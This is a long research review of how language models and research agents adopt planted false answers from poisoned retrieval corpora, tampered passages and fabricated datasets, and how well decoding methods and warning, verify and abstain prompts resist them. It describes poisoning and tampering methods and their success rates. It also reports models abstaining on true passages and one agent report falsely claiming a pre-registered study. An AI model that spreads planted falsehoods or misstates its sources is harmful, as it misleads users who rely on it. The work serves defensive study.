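The symbol ∝ means that the system rescales the results to add up to 1. The weight α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 leaves the original probabilities unchanged. In terms of the model's raw token scores, called logits, the same formula is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid c, x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid x)\right]$$

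Suppose a model has only two possible answers, each one token long. The planted answer has a probability of 60% with the passage and 20% without it, so the correct answer has 40% and 80%. With α = 1, the calculation is:

| Answer | With passage | Without passage | Before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.20 = 1.8 | 90% |
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.2 | 10% |

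The planted answer, already the more likely one, rises from 60% to 90%. The adjustment can also change which answer is more likely. If the planted answer had a probability of 40% with the passage and 10% without it, the same calculation would raise it to 80%. A system that always picks the most likely token would then switch from the correct answer to the planted one.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the passage is true. If the model's memory were wrong and the passage right, the formula would, with the same numbers, raise the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 90%. The adjustment is largest when the passage changes the model's probabilities most, which happens both when it corrects a serious error and when it introduces one.

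In Shi and colleagues' tests, the method made LLaMA-30B better at using true passages but also much more likely to adopt false answers. They used α = 1 on Natural Questions, first with the original passages and then with the answers replaced by random names, which they counted as correct. Correct answers from the original passages rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, and planted answers from the altered passages rose from 9.6% to 37.7%.

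The effect is less consistent in newer models. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that context-aware decoding raised Qwen2.5 72B's score for choosing the planted answer by 24 to 25 points but slightly lowered Llama 3 70B's. They suggest that a large model may be so confident in its stored answer that comparing its outputs with and without the passage gives only a weak signal.

Their own method uses two small models, one trained to follow passages and one trained to rely on memory, and adds the difference between their outputs to the large model's output. This raised the score by 29 to 49 points, depending on the model and dataset. An operator can also reverse the adjustment to make the large model rely more on memory.

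Researchers are still developing methods of this kind. The stated aim of *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) is to make models more faithful to their context.

### Whether the instructions act through attention

Context-aware decoding changes the final probabilities but not attention, so a model can adopt more false answers without attending more to the passage. A prompt instruction affects the model's internal computation and could change attention, how the model later processes the information it attends to, or both.

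Zhang, Meng and Collier (2024) found in *Attention Instruction* that instructions can redirect attention between documents. They gave five open models a question and three or nine documents, only one of which contained the answer. They added two sentences that told the model which document held the answer and asked it to use that document as its main reference.

With three documents, naming the one that contained the answer by number raised Llama 2's accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and naming one that didn't lowered it by as much as 25 points. Telling the models to look at the "beginning", "midsection" or "tail" of the search results had little effect unless the documents were labeled with those words. Using only ten examples, Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's average attention to the named document increased whether or not it contained the answer.

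The same researchers later studied questions that require two documents out of eighteen. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026), an instruction naming the right two raised accuracy by up to 11.5 points on real questions when those documents were in positions the models tended to neglect. Naming wrong documents reduced accuracy on these questions, but Qwen3-8B was largely unaffected when it reasoned at length before answering. Attention to the right documents increased in 20 examples, but the researchers chose them from cases where the instruction had corrected Qwen2.5-7B's answer, so the increase may be smaller in typical cases.

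Neither study tested false passages. The other documents lacked the answer but did not support a planted false answer, so a model that was directed to the wrong document and followed the instruction usually found nothing to copy. The instructions also differed from Strict because they specified which document to use, not whether to trust documents over memory.

The studies don't show that the change in attention caused the change in accuracy. An instruction that names a document could affect both separately. Zhou and colleagues recorded only the models' answers and state that their results do not identify an attention mechanism.

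It is therefore unknown whether prompt reinforcement acts through attention. To test this, researchers could measure attention to the planted answer under Strict and Soft, then hold that attention at its Soft level while running the model with the Strict prompt. If the misleading rate fell to its Soft level, the instruction would be acting mainly through that attention. If the rate stayed high, the instruction would have to work mostly in another way, such as by reducing the influence of stored knowledge.

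## Instructions to check, doubt or abstain

An operator who suspects that some documents are false can tell the model to check them, warn it that they may be misleading, or let it decline to answer. A single prompt can combine these instructions with a document-first instruction, for example by asking the model to verify a passage and then to base its answer mainly on that passage.

### Separating the check from the priority

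Lai and Huang designed *FutureBench* to measure the effects of these two parts. They took 3,629 English questions about dated news events from an existing collection and had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages of similar length for each one. The true passage supports the correct answer, the false passage supports a planted answer, and the insufficient passage contains neither answer. Of the false passages, 96.8% are fluent news-style accounts written from scratch, and the rest have a changed number or name.

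The questions fall into two groups. The 1,827 earlier questions concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported training cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The 1,802 later questions concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. The sixth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered only the later questions. The models' closed-book accuracy on the later questions ranged from 1.3 to 10.0%.

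Lai and Huang describe each prompt by which source wins a disagreement and whether the prompt asks for a check.

| Prompt | Source that wins | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Model's knowledge | None |
| Passage-first | Passage | None |
| Verify | Passage | Is the passage sufficient, consistent and relevant? |
| Weighing | Model's knowledge | Weigh the passage against what the model knows |
| Warning | Model's knowledge | None, but the passage may be deliberately misleading |
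| Knowledge-anchor | Model's knowledge | Answer from memory first, then compare |

The Baseline prompt already warns the model that the passage may be incorrect and tells it to give the answer it believes if the passage contradicts its knowledge. Verify tells the model to check the passage, abstain if it fails, and otherwise use it as "the primary basis for your decision". The model may still use its own knowledge to detect obvious contradictions. Switching from Baseline to Verify therefore adds a check, but also shifts priority from the model's knowledge to the passage.

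### Verification that displaces correct answers

On the earlier questions, Verify made all five models more likely to give the planted answer and less accurate when the passage was true.

| Model | Planted answer with false passage, Baseline | Planted answer with false passage, Verify | Correct with true passage, Baseline | Correct with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
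| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

The increase was largest for o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It switched to the planted answer on 976 questions and away from it on six. It had answered 707 of those 976 correctly under Baseline. GPT-5.1 switched to the planted answer on 599 questions, 552 of which it had answered correctly under Baseline.

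The increase was also larger on questions that the models could answer closed-book, where false-answer adoption rose by 12 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model. On questions they couldn't answer closed-book, it rose by 41 points for o4-mini and 14 for GPT-5.1, and barely changed for the other three models. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama already gave the planted answer to more than 90% of these questions, so their rates had little room to rise.

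With true passages, nearly all the lost correct answers became abstentions. Both failures occurred on some questions, including one that asked which caucus the politicians Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar had tried to form in April 2021. Under Baseline, o4-mini correctly answered the America First Caucus with either passage. Under Verify, it abstained with the true passage and answered "Freedom First Caucus" with the false one. Of the questions each model had answered correctly with both passages under Baseline, o4-mini showed both failures on 195 of 877 and GPT-5.1 on 186 of 958.

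The instructions partly explain the abstentions. Under Verify, a model is instructed to abstain if it finds the passage inadequate, even when it knows the answer, while Baseline allows it to answer from memory. It is less clear why the models found the true passages inadequate more often than the false ones. The false passages may state their answers more directly. Automated checks confirmed that each true passage contained the correct answer, but a passage can contain the right words without clearly answering the question. More direct wording may have made the false passages unusually easy to follow. This would affect the overall rates more than the comparison between prompts, which used the same passages.

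### What the check leaves out

One question asked whom Joe Biden had chosen in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, but the false passage names Julian Castro. Verify's first step is to identify what the question asks for, in this case a nominee's name. The passage gives a name, so it contains enough evidence, and it stays on the subject and doesn't contradict itself. It therefore passes every step, and o4-mini answered Castro.

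None of these steps compares the passage with anything outside it. A passage with a clumsily swapped name might contradict itself, but a language model can easily write a false account that doesn't. The model reading the passage could still use its own knowledge to reject it, but Verify calls for this only when the contradiction is obvious. A former cabinet member is a plausible nominee, so the error may not be obvious.

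Asking for an explanation did not help much. Lai and Huang selected 31 later questions that o4-mini had answered correctly both closed-book and under Baseline, but incorrectly under Verify. A new prompt asked the model to state what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer. The model still gave the planted answer in 27 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or pointing out a conflict. Because Lai and Huang chose questions the model had failed under Verify, the result doesn't show how well asking for explanations works in general.

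### Priority without a check

On the later questions, the Verify instruction lowered false-answer adoption for Claude, Llama and DeepSeek-V3 and made little difference for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Adoption rose only for o4-mini, from 80.5% to 94.2%. The reductions came almost entirely from abstention. Claude stopped giving the planted answer on 247 questions, abstaining on 243 of them and answering four correctly. Claude's accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

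To find out why the models differed, Lai and Huang compared four prompts on the 902 most recent questions. The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer.

| Model | Weighing | Baseline | Passage-first | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 90.7% | 96.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.5% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7% | 93.6% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
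| o4-mini | 69.0% | 82.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% |

The Passage-first prompt, which gives the passage priority but does not ask for a check, raised adoption in all five models. Adoption was 1.8 to 17.5 points lower under Verify than under Passage-first in every model.

With Baseline, o4-mini gave 742 planted answers out of 902 (82.3%). Passage-first added 136 and removed none, bringing the total to 878 (97.3%). Verify removed 18 of these and added two, leaving 862 (95.6%), so the check offset only 16 of the 136 additional planted answers. For Llama, Passage-first added 54 planted answers, but Verify removed a net 158, which put Llama below its Baseline rate.

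Whether Verify seems to help therefore depends partly on the prompt it replaces. An operator who switches to Verify from a document-first prompt would probably see fewer false answers, but one who switches from a prompt like Baseline might see more, especially on subjects the model knows well. The effect of Passage-first also agrees with the increase that Zhou and colleagues found under their Strict instruction.

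The four prompts differ in more than the check, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate its effect. If the passage is insufficient, Passage-first lets the model answer from memory, while Verify requires it to abstain. This abstention rule may explain some of the reduction under Verify. One shorter checking prompt did let the model use its own knowledge when the passage was unreliable. With that prompt, o4-mini gave the planted answer 89.5% of the time, less often than under Verify but more often than under Baseline.

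The test is also limited because each prompt contained a single passage with no named source, so the model had no other document to compare it with. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and classified the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92.0% of its classifications in a sample of 200 and with 99.4% of another 6,314, but GPT-5.1 was also one of the models tested. Nobody checked the classifications by hand. The newest model in the study dates from November 2025.

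### Warning the model

The warning prompt, which Lai and Huang call Adversarial-Aware, tells the model that the passage may be "deliberately misleading". It also says that the model's own knowledge takes precedence and that a passage that contradicts this knowledge is probably wrong.

On the earlier questions, Verify had caused the models to replace some correct answers with planted ones. The warning prompt restored 82.5 to 98.9% of these correct answers, depending on the model, including 546 of 552 for GPT-5.1. The models had therefore kept access to them. However, the high recovery rate is not very surprising, because the models had already answered these questions correctly with the same false passages under Baseline, which also favours the model's knowledge.

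Comparing the warning prompt with Baseline is more informative. The table gives each model's misleading rate.

| Model | Baseline | Verify | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 80% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 89% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 70% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 82% | 14% |

The warning prompt lowered the rate for every model, although Llama and GPT-4.1-mini still lost about half of their correct answers. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the warning itself, because this prompt also states the priority rule more firmly than Baseline.

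The prompt was less effective on events the model didn't know. On the 902 most recent questions, o4-mini gave the planted answer 75.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% under Baseline. When the model has no prior knowledge, the prompt only tells it to use the passage cautiously, which doesn't help it identify false passages. The weighing prompt did better, at 69.0%, but the researchers did not test it with true passages, so its effect on accuracy with them is unknown. The knowledge-anchor prompt did not help, at 84.1%.

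Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, found that warning models about misleading passages often failed even when the models knew the answer. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three sets of questions with false passages. One prompt told the model to answer strictly from the passage. The other warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put the facts first.

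Averaged over the models and question sets, the planted answer appeared about 81% of the time with the strict prompt and 57.9% of the time with the warning. Even with the warning, the models answered correctly only 25.8% of the time, compared with 68% without a passage. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, correctly answered 92.8% of one set without a passage and 36.0% with a false passage and the warning. With true passages, average accuracy was about 82% with either prompt.

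Many of the missing answers were recoverable. Jin and colleagues built a method that adjusts the probability of each possible next token y:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{user}}(y) \left( \frac{p_{\text{passage}}(y)}{p_{\text{memory}}(y)} \right)^{\lambda}$$

Here p_user comes from the ordinary prompt, p_passage from a prompt that tells the model to follow the passage, and p_memory from closed-book prompts. As in context-aware decoding, a positive λ favours the passage, but this method can also use a negative λ to favour memory. It sets λ according to how much the two sources disagree, how confident the model is with each, and what the user asked for. A separate step uses the closed-book answer directly when the model strongly prefers it. Together with the warning, the method raised the share of correct answers from 25.8% to 58.3% and lowered the share of planted answers to 22.5%.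 Average accuracy with true passages fell from about 82% to 78%.

A warning may also fail when the documents are biased but not false. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, gave seven open models 45 documents that mostly supported either office work or remote work. The study asked the models for decisions about a company's policies and scored each from 0 (office) to 2 (remote). Without a warning, decisions differed by an average of about 0.60 points between the two sets of documents. A warning that an untrusted system had selected the documents, possibly to favour one side, reduced this difference by only 0.025 points, which was not statistically significant. Three of the seven models did slightly worse with the warning.

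These were synthetic opinions, so the result does not directly concern false facts, but it illustrates the general problem that a warning about biased documents doesn't supply the missing ones. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found that a verification prompt worked very well in five security tasks, but only because the model could check the documents against something more reliable, such as source code.

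### Letting the model decline

A model that can't tell whether a passage is true could still avoid repeating a falsehood by not answering. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, would do this. Each prompt contained five passages. None of them had the answer in the missing condition, while in the misleading condition one passage was edited to give a wrong answer and the other four gave none. When the question was who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", the edited passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

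Setiawan tested three prompts. The first asked the models to answer from the passages and didn't mention abstaining. The second told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information, and the third told them to reason about whether the passages did before deciding. With the second prompt, models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 14 to 74% when one passage was misleading, depending on the model and question set.

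The table gives averages over the three models and two sets of questions. The last two methods start with the second prompt and then compare the result with a closed-book answer.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with true passages |
|---|---|---|
| No advice about abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
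| Abstain if the closed-book answer differs | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Across all five methods, the models gave 2,350 answers in the misleading condition. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted name or value, 36.2% gave some other wrong answer, and 4.3% were correct. The 4.3% figure may understate the models' ability to resist a false passage, because they usually had no correct answer to fall back on (their closed-book accuracy on these questions was 12.0%) and the prompts told them to answer using only the passages.

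Under those rules, a model had no obvious reason to abstain. The edited passage contained enough information to answer the question, and none of the other four contradicted it. A person who had never heard of Tami Lynn would probably also have answered Anne Archer. The result shows that telling a model to abstain when evidence is missing doesn't protect against false evidence, but it gives less support to the claim that the models ignored something they knew.

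In the misleading condition, the models abstained on an average of 81.7% of questions that combine facts from two documents, compared with 52.4% of simpler questions, across all the methods. Setiawan suggests that changing one name often breaks the link between the two facts, which makes the passages look inconsistent. Checking for consistency may therefore help against crude edits.

Comparing the passages with a closed-book answer was the most effective way to reduce false answers, but it also removed many correct ones. With five true passages, the simplest comparison made the models abstain on 49.8% of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Many of these abstentions happened because the model's closed-book answer was wrong. In an additional test with Llama, Setiawan replaced the closed-book answer in the contradiction check with the correct answer. Needless abstentions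 with true passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the model answered about as few of the misleading questions as before.

### When the passage is right and the model is out of date

A model's knowledge stops at the end of its training data, so a true report of a recent event can look like a mistake. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an early test in which Gemini 3, whose initial training data ended in 2024, accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery for saying it was 2025. It accepted the date once it had access to live information. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes a test by Wired magazine, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, in which ChatGPT denied that the capture had happened.

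Both cases show how a model that relies on its memory can be confidently wrong about recent events, although neither shows a model rejecting a correct retrieved document. The warning prompt's statement that a contradictory passage is probably wrong would make this problem worse in a system that retrieves mostly accurate news.

The benefit of a warning therefore depends on how often the passages are false. Suppose that a fraction f of questions come with a false passage. The warning lowers false-answer adoption by g percentage points on those questions and lowers accuracy by c points on the rest. If avoiding a planted answer is worth as much as keeping a correct one, the warning is worthwhile when

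$$f \, g > (1 - f) \, c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f > \frac{c}{g + c}$$

For o4-mini on the most recent questions in *FutureBench*, the warning lowered adoption by 7.1 points compared with Baseline and lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. The warning would therefore be worthwhile only if more than about 26% of the passages were false. For GPT-5.1 on the earlier questions, it lowered adoption by about 21 points and changed accuracy by less than one point. Even if it lowered accuracy by a full point, it would be worthwhile once 5% of the passages were false.

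These thresholds apply to a choice between the warning prompt and Baseline. Verify is harder to justify for o4-mini on recent events, because it lowered accuracy by the same 2.5 points as the warning but raised adoption to 95.6%. A falsehood about a drug dose may do far more harm than a missing answer, which would lower the threshold.

Even if the warning lowers average accuracy on true passages only slightly, it could lower accuracy much more on facts that have changed. A model might have no answer about an event after its cutoff, or it might have an outdated one that it treats as correct. If it followed the warning, it would be cautious in the first case and reject the passage in the second. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) found that models that process both images and text used correct retrieved information significantly less well when it updated something they had learned than when it was entirely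 new to them.

Adjusting the level of distrust doesn't remove the trade-off. When Jin and colleagues made their method favour memory more strongly, Qwen2.5 14B generally became more accurate with false passages and less accurate with true ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compared several methods and found that those designed to follow the passage failed badly when it was wrong, while one that relied on memory gained nothing when the passage was right. It recommends setting the level of trust according to how reliable the passages are and whether the model has useful knowledge of the subject. On questions about drug doses, the models' closed-book answers were wrong more than half the time, and no setting kept the risk of error low when memory was favoured.

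Training a model to resist misleading text can have the same drawback. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained only on misleading examples may learn to distrust everything in the prompt. Its method therefore also includes matched examples where the added text is correct or irrelevant, so the model loses reward if it rejects useful information.

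## Effects in complete search systems and agents

Most of the experiments described so far placed an edited passage directly in the prompt. In a working search system, the retriever must first find the false text, and the model usually receives it with other documents. An author may also slant the facts without writing anything plainly false. Studies that include some of these features still find that false documents mislead models, but how much depends heavily on what else the system retrieves.

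### Misleading posts from Reddit

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, built a test called RAGuard from existing documents rather than ones written for an experiment. They collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, and sorted them into true and false. They then searched Reddit for posts related to each claim, which gave them 16,331 documents. The models had to judge whether each claim was true.

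To sort the documents, the researchers had GPT-4 judge each claim using a single document. They labelled the document supporting if GPT-4 judged the claim correctly, misleading if wrongly, and unrelated if it found the document irrelevant. About 11% of the documents were misleading, 16% were supporting and the rest were unrelated. The misleading posts rarely contain explicit falsehoods. In one case, the model treated a post about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as contradicting a claim about 2010.

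The table shows the percentage of correct judgements for five of the eight models.

| Model | No documents | Top document | Top five documents | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

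All eight models did worse with retrieval than without it, even though the prompts warned that the documents might be unrelated or wrong. The loss was 0.9 to 4.8 percentage points with one retrieved document and 0.5 to 12.2 points with five. The models received at least one misleading document for 21.3% of claims when the system retrieved one document and for 44.8% when it retrieved five.

Misleading documents may not account for the whole loss, because unrelated posts can also distract a model. Retrieval is also unlikely to help much when the corpus contains only Reddit posts. The result shows that retrieval from a poor corpus can be worse than no retrieval, but a system that searched news archives or official statistics might do much better.

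The last column probably overstates the harm. GPT-4 might have misjudged some of those claims even without a document, and the labelling did not rule this out. The first column also covers every claim, while the last covers only the 788 that had a misleading document, which may be harder than average. A fairer comparison would use the models' closed-book accuracy on those 788 claims.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Corrective RAG, a method that scores the relevance of retrieved documents and searches the web when the scores are low. Llama 2 judged 50.6% of claims correctly without documents and 37.2% with this method. They did not test Llama 2 with ordinary retrieval, which might have lowered its accuracy even more.

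### Health questions and the other documents

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled web documents for these questions as helpful if they agreed with the medical consensus and harmful if they contradicted it. The researchers added false documents generated by language models. For the most effective kind, called Liar, the model wrote a document from scratch to support the wrong answer.

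In the main test, the researchers themselves supplied the one document in each prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the medical consensus when the question was neutrally worded.

| Document | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
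| Harmful, written by people | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Liar | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

On general health questions, a real harmful page roughly halved the accuracy of both models, and a Liar document reduced it almost to zero. The models resisted false documents about COVID-19 better. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more thoroughly on pandemic misinformation, but they did not test this explanation. The two sets of documents came from different collections, so the COVID-19 pages may have been less persuasive.

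The user's framing of the question also affected accuracy. For a treatment that works, a consistent question began "My doctor told me that Dupixent can treat eczema" and asked how it works, while an inconsistent question expressed disbelief and asked the model to agree. Without a document, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the consistent general health questions correctly and 66.7% of the inconsistent ones. A harmful document lowered these figures to 50.9% and 32.6%, while a helpful one raised them to 97.4% and 93.0%, nearly removing the difference.

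The researchers report that accuracy was always highest on consistent questions and lowest on inconsistent ones, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, with helpful documents about COVID-19, GPT-5 answered 86.0% of the consistent questions correctly and 95.8% of the inconsistent ones. Besides expressing different user beliefs, the wordings also cite different sources, one a doctor and the other hearsay.

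Further tests with GPT-4.1 combined true and false documents. With a Liar document alone, the model answered 1.7% of the consistent general health questions correctly. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. The order made little difference, and both scores were far below the 92.5% GPT-4.1 achieved with no documents.

The ratio of helpful to false text segments had a larger effect. GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly when eight of ten segments were helpful and two were false, but it answered 4.3% of the consistent general health questions correctly when eight came from Liar documents and two were helpful. The majority always came first in the prompt, so position may have contributed, although it mattered little in the paired test.

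In another test, a reranking model chose the ten segments from all the available documents. More than nine of the ten were generated false text, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of the neutral general health questions correctly. This result is less alarming for real searches, because few real subjects are likely to have a corpus like the one tested. The researchers had added six generated documents for every helpful one, so generated false text made up 77% of the general health documents before the reranker chose any.

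Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 combinations of retriever, model and other settings in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a poisoned one by about nine percentage points. Adding a second, clean database reduced the influence of the poisoned text, but poisoning both databases increased it. The second database was a copy of the first, so the benefit came from more clean copies competing for places among the retrieved passages, not from new evidence.

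### Removing the false passages

A system may give a planted answer for reasons unrelated to the attack. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, therefore compared each answer with the one the same system gave before they added false passages to the corpus. They then removed the false passages from the prompt, kept the other passages in the same order, and ran the model again.

They used Zou and colleagues' false passages, a dense retriever that returned five passages, and Llama-3-8B. The table shows the number of answers out of 100 questions from each dataset.

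| | Natural Questions, one false passage | Natural Questions, five | HotpotQA, one | HotpotQA, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer present | 64 | 92 | 60 | 96 |
| Newly present after the attack | 62 | 90 | 46 | 79 |
| New, and gone after removal | 60 | 87 | 45 | 74 |

On Natural Questions, adding five false passages per question changed 90 answers to the planted one, and removing the passages reversed 87 of those changes. The attack success rate was 92% on Natural Questions and 96% on HotpotQA, but this rate also counts answers that contained the planted answer before the attack, as 17 did on HotpotQA.

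The removal test gives stronger evidence than attack success rate because it compares two runs of the same question, with the same model and settings, changing only whether the false passages are present. If the planted answer appears only when they are present, it depended on them. Attack success rate does not include this comparison for individual questions.

When each question had five false passages, they filled most of the five places in the prompt, so removing them left the model with little or nothing to read. The test with a single false passage is closer to ordinary use, and removing it eliminated 60 of the 62 new planted answers. The test only checks whether the planted answer is gone, not whether the answer that replaces it is correct. It also doesn't show how the model processed the passages internally.

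Dahal and Xiong also tested keeping only one false passage at a time. On Natural Questions, a single false passage was enough to produce the planted answer in 91 of the 92 cases. The other copies were therefore mostly unnecessary to mislead this model, though they may help an attack by displacing true passages.

All these figures count any mention of the planted answer as adoption, even one that rejects it. GPT-4o-mini judged all 100 HotpotQA answers from the test with one false passage, including the 60 counted as adoption. It found that only 35 endorsed the planted answer and was uncertain about nine. The 90 changed answers on Natural Questions may also include some that mentioned the planted answer without endorsing it.

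The scoring rule can also change whether a defence appears to work. TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and compares the rest with the model's knowledge, appeared to make no overall difference on HotpotQA with one false passage. It removed the planted answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so the number containing it stayed at 60. The researchers read these 40 pairs of responses and confirmed 16 of the removals but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the new response mentioned the planted answer but questioned or rejected it. A simpler defence, instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised the number of endorsements of the planted answer from 35 to 61.

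### Tampering after retrieval

An attacker might also alter documents that the system has already retrieved, for example by breaking into the server that stores them temporarily. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) simulated this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. A program changed names or numbers in the retrieved passages, or inserted a negation. Because the program made these changes after retrieval, any difference in the answers had to come from how the model handled the altered text.

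Each prompt contained three passages. Among the questions the model answered correctly with the original passages, the fooled rate is the share it no longer answered correctly after the changes.

| Passages altered | Fooled rate | Answers containing an altered value | Answers declining to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
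| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The model stopped giving correct answers far more often than it repeated the false ones. When all three passages were altered, it mostly declined to answer. Of the answers that contained an altered value, 57.6% also said that the information was insufficient, so even a refusal could repeat the falsehood. The model repeated changed names and numbers in 15.2% of cases but repeated inserted negations in only 1.1%, although the program that checked for repeated negations probably missed some.

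The steady rise in the fooled rate is harder to interpret because the rows cover different mixes of questions. The program could alter a passage only if it found a suitable name, number or verb. The test used 37 distinct questions. Fasolino also replaced an earlier version of the experiment, and withdrew its ranking of the three kinds of change, after finding that a programming error had altered one passage in the supposedly clean condition.

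The control results may explain why the altered passages misled the model so easily. It answered 83.7% of questions correctly without documents and 77.6% with the original passages. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer every question. The prompt for both kinds of passage told it to answer only from the context. Fasolino concludes that this instruction kept the model from using its own knowledge, so it had nothing to weigh against the altered text. This fits the results for document-first instructions, but the closed-book test had to use a different prompt, so the six-point gap between 83.7% and 77.6% isn't an exact measure of how much retrieval lowered accuracy.

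### Research agents and a false dataset

A research agent may search for its own sources, analyse them and write a report, so a false source can affect several steps. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested three such agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The topics were hiring discrimination, fertility and immigration in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of AI use on motivation.

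For each topic, the researchers altered a genuine dataset to support a false or misleading conclusion. They added an explanatory file that argued for that conclusion, and made the dataset available through a search tool alongside the public datasets on four well-known platforms. A different researcher, who had not seen the alterations, wrote the prompts, which asked for research on the topic without mentioning any dataset.

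Across 450 runs, the agents retrieved the false dataset 84.2% of the time. In 49.6% of runs, the final report presented the dataset's findings without any caveat or sign that the agent had noticed a problem. This second rate was 62.0% for Gemini, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex. Versions of the datasets that pushed the conclusion in opposite directions succeeded about equally often.

The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6.0% of runs, and when they did, they usually attributed it to a mistake in method. Some reports made the false dataset look more credible than its own description did. One falsely stated that the data came from a pre-registered study. Other reports questioned the genuine dataset after the false dataset's explanatory file criticised it.

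The researchers compared a one-sentence prompt with a longer one that asked for a critical analysis of the evidence.

| | One-sentence prompt | Critical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the false dataset | 90.7% | 76.7% |
| Report drew the false conclusion | 61.3% | 26.7% |
| Agent flagged the manipulation | 3.3% | 6.0% |

The critical prompt more than halved false conclusions, but the small difference in detection could easily be due to chance. Part of the improvement came from agents that never found the dataset, sometimes because their search terms were too broad or too narrow. An agent that misses a false dataset this way has not become better at recognising one, and it could miss a good dataset for the same reason.

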